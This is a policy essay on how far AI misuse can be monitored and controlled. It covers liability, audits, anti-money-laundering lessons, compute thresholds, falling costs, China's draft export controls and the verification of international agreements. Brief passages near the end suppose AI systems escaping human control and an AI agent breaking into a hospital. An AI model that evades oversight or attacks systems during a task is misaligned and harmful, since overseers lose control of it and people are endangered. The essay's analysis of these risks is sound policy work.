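A government that makes companies liable for harm doesn't have to watch them constantly. If a company expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to use what it knows about its product to prevent them. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules are due to treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system could then claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

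Evidence that liability makes people more careful is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that traffic deaths rose by about 6% in American states that limited drivers' liability for accidents. Other researchers have found little or no effect from the same laws. No comparable study covers AI companies.

Liability also works only if the victim can tell who caused the harm. A patient whose doctor relied on a chatbot may learn this from the hospital's records. Someone who loses money to an AI-written scam email probably can't tell which model wrote it. Even if the victim finds the culprit, and it is a student who altered an open-weight model, the student can't pay millions in compensation. Liability therefore works much better against large companies with identifiable customers than against anonymous users.

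### Auditing a sample

An auditor can learn a lot from a few hundred records chosen at random. If a share *q* of a company's records breaks the rules, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Sampling is a good way to check whether a company follows its procedures, but it is unlikely to catch rare misuse. If a cloud company failed to check the identity of 1% of its customers, an auditor who looked at 300 customer files would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. But if only one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 conversations has a 0.3% chance of including one. The auditor must also choose the sample from a complete list, or the company can leave out its worst cases.

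Field experiments show that audits can change behaviour. Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where officials were stealing some of the money. He reported in 2007 that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, though some theft continued even when an audit was certain.

It also matters who pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms often reported false readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI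 companies mostly choose their own evaluators, and several can remove passages from the published results.

### Protecting insiders who speak up

Employees sometimes know things that no log or audit would reveal, such as an order to switch off a safety check. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies for a 2010 paper. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases.

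This evidence suggests that rewards help, although healthcare fraud may also be easier for employees to recognise. It doesn't show how much fraud the prospect of a whistleblower deterred. There is no such evidence for AI yet.

California's SB 53 bars developers of advanced models from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks if they report a serious danger to the public. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on more general laws. Insider reports are also most useful against misuse by organisations, because a person who misuses a model alone at home has no colleagues to report them.

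### The record of anti-money-laundering rules

Banks have monitored their customers for the US government since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. They verify customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Ansari considers this the closest existing model for monitoring AI use, because it also relies on private companies to watch huge numbers of small events. The bank system has been running long enough to show what partial monitoring costs and achieves.

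Financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, according to a survey cited by Judge and Kashyap (2024) in *Anti-Money Laundering*. American institutions filed 3.6 million reports of suspicious activity that year, up from just over 60,000 in 1996.

Authorities recover only a small share of criminal money. Between 2010 and 2014, EU authorities froze an estimated 2.2% of criminal proceeds each year and confiscated 1.1%, according to Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. The confiscation rate was still below 2% in January 2026, as Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reported. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect of anti-money laundering controls on criminal finances worldwide at less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*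 (2021) quotes his figures, in which authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion.

These figures make the rules look worse than they are. Estimates of the total amount of criminal money are largely guesswork, and a system that deterred most money laundering would have little left to seize. The reports also have other uses. Judge and Kashyap describe an official survey of six American law enforcement agencies in which 72% of staff had used the reports in existing cases. Over three years, more than 83% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution had a main suspect with a related report on file. That doesn't prove the report helped, since banks file so many. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the rules are clearly better than nothing but fall far short of what they could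 achieve.

An AI provider under a similar duty could easily file too many reports, because most of the conversations its classifiers flag are harmless. Some banks may already file weak reports to protect themselves, although Judge and Kashyap say the available data aren't enough to show whether they do.

Criminals also move to places with less supervision. When banks became stricter, more money could flow through businesses such as money-transfer shops, which the authorities supervise much less closely. Open-weight models offer a similar alternative to people who want to avoid a provider's checks. These models may be harder to regulate than money-transfer shops, which have an owner and an address.

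Reporting thresholds can also go out of date. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s. As of 2024, that figure had not changed, although Ansari cites the financial system as an example of regulators adjusting thresholds over time. Inflation has gradually brought far more ordinary transactions under the rule, and a fixed threshold for computing power would go out of date much faster.

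Monitoring harms some honest customers. Judge and Kashyap describe a conflict between effective monitoring, civil liberties and access to banking. A bank that fears a fine may refuse customers who are expensive to check, such as recent immigrants with few documents. AI providers might turn away the same people if they had to verify everyone.

American regulators have also enforced these rules for decades without a standard for whether a bank's programme is effective, as the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN (2026), acknowledged when it proposed one in April. They can count enforcement activity, such as the 198 whistleblower reports FinCEN received and the more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties it imposed in the 2025 financial year, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. But until an effectiveness standard applies, a bank can do well in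 an inspection by completing paperwork that doesn't help to catch criminals.

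## How do these limits change what AI policy can achieve?

AI regulators, like bank regulators, will find it easier to count fines than to measure how much harm their rules prevent. A rule can work well at every company it covers and still achieve little, because much of the misuse happens outside those companies or moves elsewhere once the rule takes effect.

### A rough model of leverage

A policy's leverage is how much it can change what people do, given what the authorities can observe and enforce. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, multiplies three shares:

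fall in harmful activity = *r* × *e* × *s*

Here *r* is the share of the harmful activity that the rule reaches, *e* is the share of that activity it stops, and *s* is the share of the stopped activity that doesn't start again somewhere else.

Suppose criminals use AI models to run 1,000 fraud campaigns a year, and a government orders every company that hosts a model to block them. The criminals use hosted models for 800 of the campaigns, and the companies block 720 of those. Half of the blocked campaigns then resume with open-weight models run on the criminals' own computers. The order therefore prevents 360 campaigns, or 36% of the total, and 640 continue.

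| Limit | Factor it lowers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user can see the use | Reach (*r*) | An open-weight model on a private computer |
| The evidence is ambiguous | Effect (*e*) | A request that reads the same from a security tester and a thief |
| Penalties are hard to impose | Effect (*e*) | A fine on a company in a country that won't collect it |
| Substitutes are easy to find | Share not displaced (*s*) | Another provider, or a reseller's account |

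If the companies improved their filters to stop 99% of the campaigns on their machines, the total fall would rise only from 36% to about 40%. If the government instead halved the switching, the fall would be 54%. Better filters could even reduce the fall to 24% if they annoyed so many customers that an alternative became popular and 70% of the blocked criminals found it.

Nobody has measured all three shares for any AI rule. The model also gives every campaign equal weight, although one attack on a power grid matters more than a hundred fake invoices. It also leaves out the chance that criminals do less damage with their second-choice tool.

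### Slowing, attributing, deterring and preventing

How much the authorities need to see depends on what they are trying to do.

| Aim | What the authorities must be able to see | Example of a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Slow an activity | Little about individual users, if they control something the users need in bulk | Limits on chip exports |
| Attribute an act | Detailed records of one case, after the event | Stored logs |
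| Deter offenders | Enough cases, and enough offenders' identities, to make a penalty likely | Audits and fines |
| Prevent an act | Nearly every attempt, before it succeeds | Screening of DNA orders |

Prevention usually needs the most visibility, because a rule can't stop attempts it doesn't cover. If it covers 80% of attempts, at least 20% will get past it, however good the filters are. That may be acceptable for fake reviews but not for engineered viruses. The exceptions are defences at the target, such as security updates, which don't require anyone to monitor AI use.

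Attribution requires detailed records of a single case, and those records must be saved before anyone knows they will matter. If a hospital discovers a break-in six weeks after it happened, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days may have no relevant records left to give the police.

Slowing AI development requires the least visibility, because a government can reduce the number of chips that reach a country without identifying the people who would have used them. But these limits are a tool for slowing large developers, and a government that presents them as a way to prevent terrorists from designing a virus is promising something they are not suited to do.

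### Thresholds that count only training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what 10,000 H200 chips do in 60 days at a fifth of their top speed. The provider must then assess the risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk.

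A threshold for training compute made sense when developers improved their models mainly by expanding the first and longest stage of training. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could track this growth through companies' use of chips and energy, and roughly predict a model's abilities from what went into it. The rules applied to a few large companies that could afford to comply.

Developers and users now have more ways to improve a model without passing the threshold. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of improvement that don't depend on a better underlying model.

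One way to improve a model's results without more training is to use more computation when running it, which training thresholds don't count. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts at a problem and combine the best parts. With one such technique, a small Qwen model with four billion weights performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

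People can also build better systems around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown, exploitable security flaw. Once such a system's design is public, others can copy it. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as the same kind of improvement. Fine-tuning uses training compute, but typically too little to have any legal effect. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute.

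Finally, a user may have data the developer lacks, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Without the user's data, the developer can't test for such gains before release.

Even the training total is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it should include failed runs, or the computing a developer uses to generate training data. Suppose a developer's final run takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, an abandoned run took 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and generating the data took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The final run alone is below the EU's threshold, but the three together are above it. Two laws with the same threshold could therefore cover different models if they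 count computing differently, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the narrower count.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what tools and extra computation can achieve. Big Sleep, for example, needed one of the most capable models of its time. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want to keep rules based on training, but they worry that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the best systems get no better. Many of them work for Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how governments regulate its models, but the additional measures they suggest would apply to the company too.

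A training threshold is still an easy way to decide which developers should report to a regulator, but it does not reliably identify which systems are safe enough to ignore.

### How quickly a control wears out

Controls based on cost also weaken with time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest at first and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. If a task costs $1 million today, these rates would have the following effects:

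| Years from now | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year | Cost if it falls 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77,000 | $213,000 |
| 2 | $5,900 | $45,000 |
| 3 | $460 | $9,600 |

More generally, if a task costs *C* now, someone can afford to spend *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, the person has to wait

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*k*) years

A person with $1,000 would wait 2.7 years at the faster rate and 4.5 years at the slower one. By the same formula, a partial control that makes the task ten times as expensive delays everyone by ln(10)/ln(*k*) years, or about 11 months at the faster rate and 18 months at the slower one.

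These figures are rough because Roodman and Bye measured the price of answering questions in mathematics, science and games, while a real break-in also needs planning, checking and some luck. Estimates of the yearly fall in price also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that put it at 10-fold to 1,000-fold, and another that found only 3.23-fold on a mathematics test. At the lowest rate, the $1 million task would still cost about $96,000 after two years.

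A provider's controls lose most of their value when an equally capable open-weight model can run on hardware that ordinary people own. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A low price alone doesn't defeat these controls, because a provider can still make a cheap hosted model refuse requests.

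Fixed training thresholds go out of date in two ways. As training becomes more efficient, models with a given ability fall below the threshold, and as budgets grow, many unremarkable models rise above it.

No single threshold solves both problems, because they come from different goals. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know what the most advanced developers are doing can raise its threshold as they grow. But to keep a particular ability away from terrorists, it has to lower the threshold every year and eventually monitor people with gaming computers.

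### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft treats the same model differently depending on how it leaves the country. The table lists the terms reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and what the government could still do afterwards.

| How foreigners get the technology | Treatment in the draft | What China could still do later |
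|---|---|---|
| They use a model through an API, website or app | Not covered | Order the company to cut off access |
| A company deploys a restricted model abroad | Covered, with simpler licensing for Chinese companies' own computing centres | Put pressure on the company, if it still runs the machines |
| A company makes restricted technology open source | Covered, with simpler licensing | Very little |
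| They use technology that is already public | Not covered | Very little |

The Chinese government thus wants to check transfers before it loses control of the technology, and does not try to recall models that people have already downloaded. Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, while the ministry prepares final rules. Within a week, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

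The strictest controls cover a narrower group. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, describes a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The ban would also cover agents that serve defence, core government work or important information infrastructure. Organisations the state already supervises hold much of this technology, so the ban should be easier to enforce than one on ordinary commercial models. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that other controls apply to top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents, chip design and large computing clusters.

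Commercial interests could explain the exemptions just as well as concerns about enforceability do. Chinese models have won foreign customers with low prices, and the draft lets DeepSeek and Alibaba keep selling to them. The API exemption also leaves a gap, because a foreign developer could distil a Chinese model through its API, much as Chinese developers have distilled Claude.

The United States has chosen to restrict remote access to chips, whereas China's draft does not restrict remote access to models. The difference makes sense because renting a chip gives a foreign developer the computing power that Washington wants to withhold, while using a chatbot provides only answers, not the model itself. But China may not keep its exemption. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials met in July and discussed limiting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models.

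### Controlling the chokepoints while they last

Some people want governments to use the remaining chokepoints as firmly as they can, by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that stop models from helping attackers. They argue that a single attack with an engineered virus could kill millions of people, that some groups would certainly try, and that society has no reliable defence yet. Very few companies make the best chips and models today, so governments that wait may never find control this easy again.

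*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, makes the opposing case. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. If a discovery made training much cheaper, a country that had relied on keeping models scarce would have no other defence.

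Supporters can answer that chips are a physical bottleneck, at least for the largest developers. Toner thinks export controls can realistically limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement. The controls can therefore greatly affect China's leading developers while having almost no effect on a terrorist group.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controls also become harder to apply as the number of advanced developers grows, and that they block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

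### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest AI developers as organisations. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In 2025, they expected five to ten American companies to be working at the frontier. A regulator can identify such companies from their spending without deciding what counts as a new model.

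The approach also covers dangers that aren't specific to any one model. A developer might protect a valuable training method poorly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where American law often regulates the bank because its products change quickly and one bad decision can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one by one.

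It also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, as a law would if it applied only to models that had shown them.

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such an attempt would be obvious. But if dangerous abilities spread to small developers, they write, "we do not have any very good answer", though they recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

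Goemans and colleagues warn that company rules can also favour companies that are already large, or become a paperwork exercise. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering another form of industry rule-making, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers know more about their own systems than officials do, but critics fear that the industry would control the body meant to regulate it.

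### Using the delay to prepare

Toner accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread and asks what governments should do in the meantime. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

For hacking at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the buffer began with the model's restricted release in April 2026. If open-weight models catch up within a year, the buffer will end by about April 2027. A large bank can do a lot in that time, but a small hospital may need most of it to get a budget approved.

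Governments can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the release of dangerous models or by predicting new abilities earlier. Toner supports both. Her examples of preparation include helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She says experts in those fields should choose the actual measures.

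Toner's plan depends on having enough time. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no time to adapt. Several threats might also arrive in the same year. She acknowledges that adaptation could fail in such cases, and she is even less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. But progress that fast would also make any attempt to keep the models scarce fail sooner.

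### Resilience first

Others would make preparation the main policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the models can do. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central".

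The Knight essay supports this with the history of computer security. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Software companies responded by improving their products, paying people to report flaws and delivering updates faster. Governments did not restrict computers. For years there have been free tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, and both attackers and defenders use them.

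That history is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. A company can fix a software flaw in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so they suggest blocking biological attacks at earlier steps, for example by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

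Resilience can also displace attacks rather than prevent them. If one hospital improves its security, a gang can attack another, so the total harm may hardly fall until most hospitals have improved. That requires money and cooperation from thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why politicians prefer to restrict a few AI companies, which a president can sometimes do alone.

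Toner supports limited delays to address misuse, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that restricting access might help in the short run. Both oppose trying to keep dangerous models scarce indefinitely, and the evidence on falling costs supports them. Neither settles how much present freedom is worth giving up for a few extra months of preparation.

### What wider monitoring could cost

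More monitoring would extend a rule's reach, but the further it moved from data centres towards individuals, the more innocent people it would put under surveillance. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The equivalent for AI would be inspecting private computers.

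Goemans and colleagues describe a more selective system for cloud companies. A company would open particular logs only if a classifier had detected possible misuse, the customer's computing use had also jumped, and no verified purpose explained both. This would expose far fewer people than reading all logs. The system would still need customers' consent or a change in the law, and Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

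Restrictions can damage research too. The American government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those limits, and the same technology now protects online banking. The case shows that officials can misjudge which uses of a technology will matter most. It doesn't show that every limit on AI would be a mistake, because encryption is mainly a defence.

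Officials can also use a chokepoint for purposes other than safety. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group that favours AI regulation, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If a government doesn't publish its criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped a dangerous model or punished a company it disliked. But without government checks, executives alone decide what to release. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of officials misusing their power while keeping those checks in place.

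Another reason for modest monitoring now is that if an AI-assisted attack killed thousands of people, a frightened legislature would probably accept far more intrusive measures than anyone is proposing today.

### Promises between governments

No country alone can control the whole supply of AI, so some policies need international agreements. The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they also set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI. Governments could check some promises much better than others.

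| Promise | What the other side could check now | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build no data centre above a certain size | Satellite images of buildings and power lines | Smaller sites working together |
| Keep each training run below a limit | A rough maximum, from a site's power supply | The true total, and runs split between sites |
| Tell the other side about serious incidents | Whether reports arrive | Incidents that the government leaves out |
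| Launch no AI-assisted attacks on power grids | Some attacks, after they happen | Preparations, and attacks through other groups |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Public statements and published policy | Software in a secret command system |

A site's power supply can sometimes show that the site has not carried out a training run above a given size. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site that can draw only 14 megawatts can power about 10,000 H200s. At their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would need almost four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An observer could therefore conclude that the site had not completed a run of that size within two months, unless it had more efficient chips or was working with other sites. The power supply couldn't show that a training run had exceeded a lower limit, because the chips might have been doing other work, such as simulating the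 climate.

Toner thinks special features in chips could eventually help to verify agreements between the United States and China, but they need much more technical work. Until then, verifying a limit on training would depend on inspectors, and a government might refuse to admit them to sites where it also does military work. A limit on how a government uses its models would be even harder to check, because it can use the same weights to plan supply routes and attacks.

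An agreement that nobody can verify may still change behaviour. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* concludes that the treaty probably reduced the influence of biological weapons on world affairs. Hardly any state would admit to having them, and scientists could not say openly that they worked on them. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit people, share results or threaten an enemy with the weapons.

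Promises between countries to limit AI are safest when each side would want to keep its own even if the other cheated. China, for example, has good reason to keep a faulty model from launching its missiles whatever the United States does. A promise to stop training more powerful models is riskier because a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead over one that kept its word. Governments would need much better verification before they relied on a promise like that.

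The incident channel needs less trust. If an AI agent running in one country broke into a hospital in the other, the first country's government could quickly say that nobody had ordered the attack. The other government couldn't confirm this at once, but it would have a reason to wait for the logs before retaliating.
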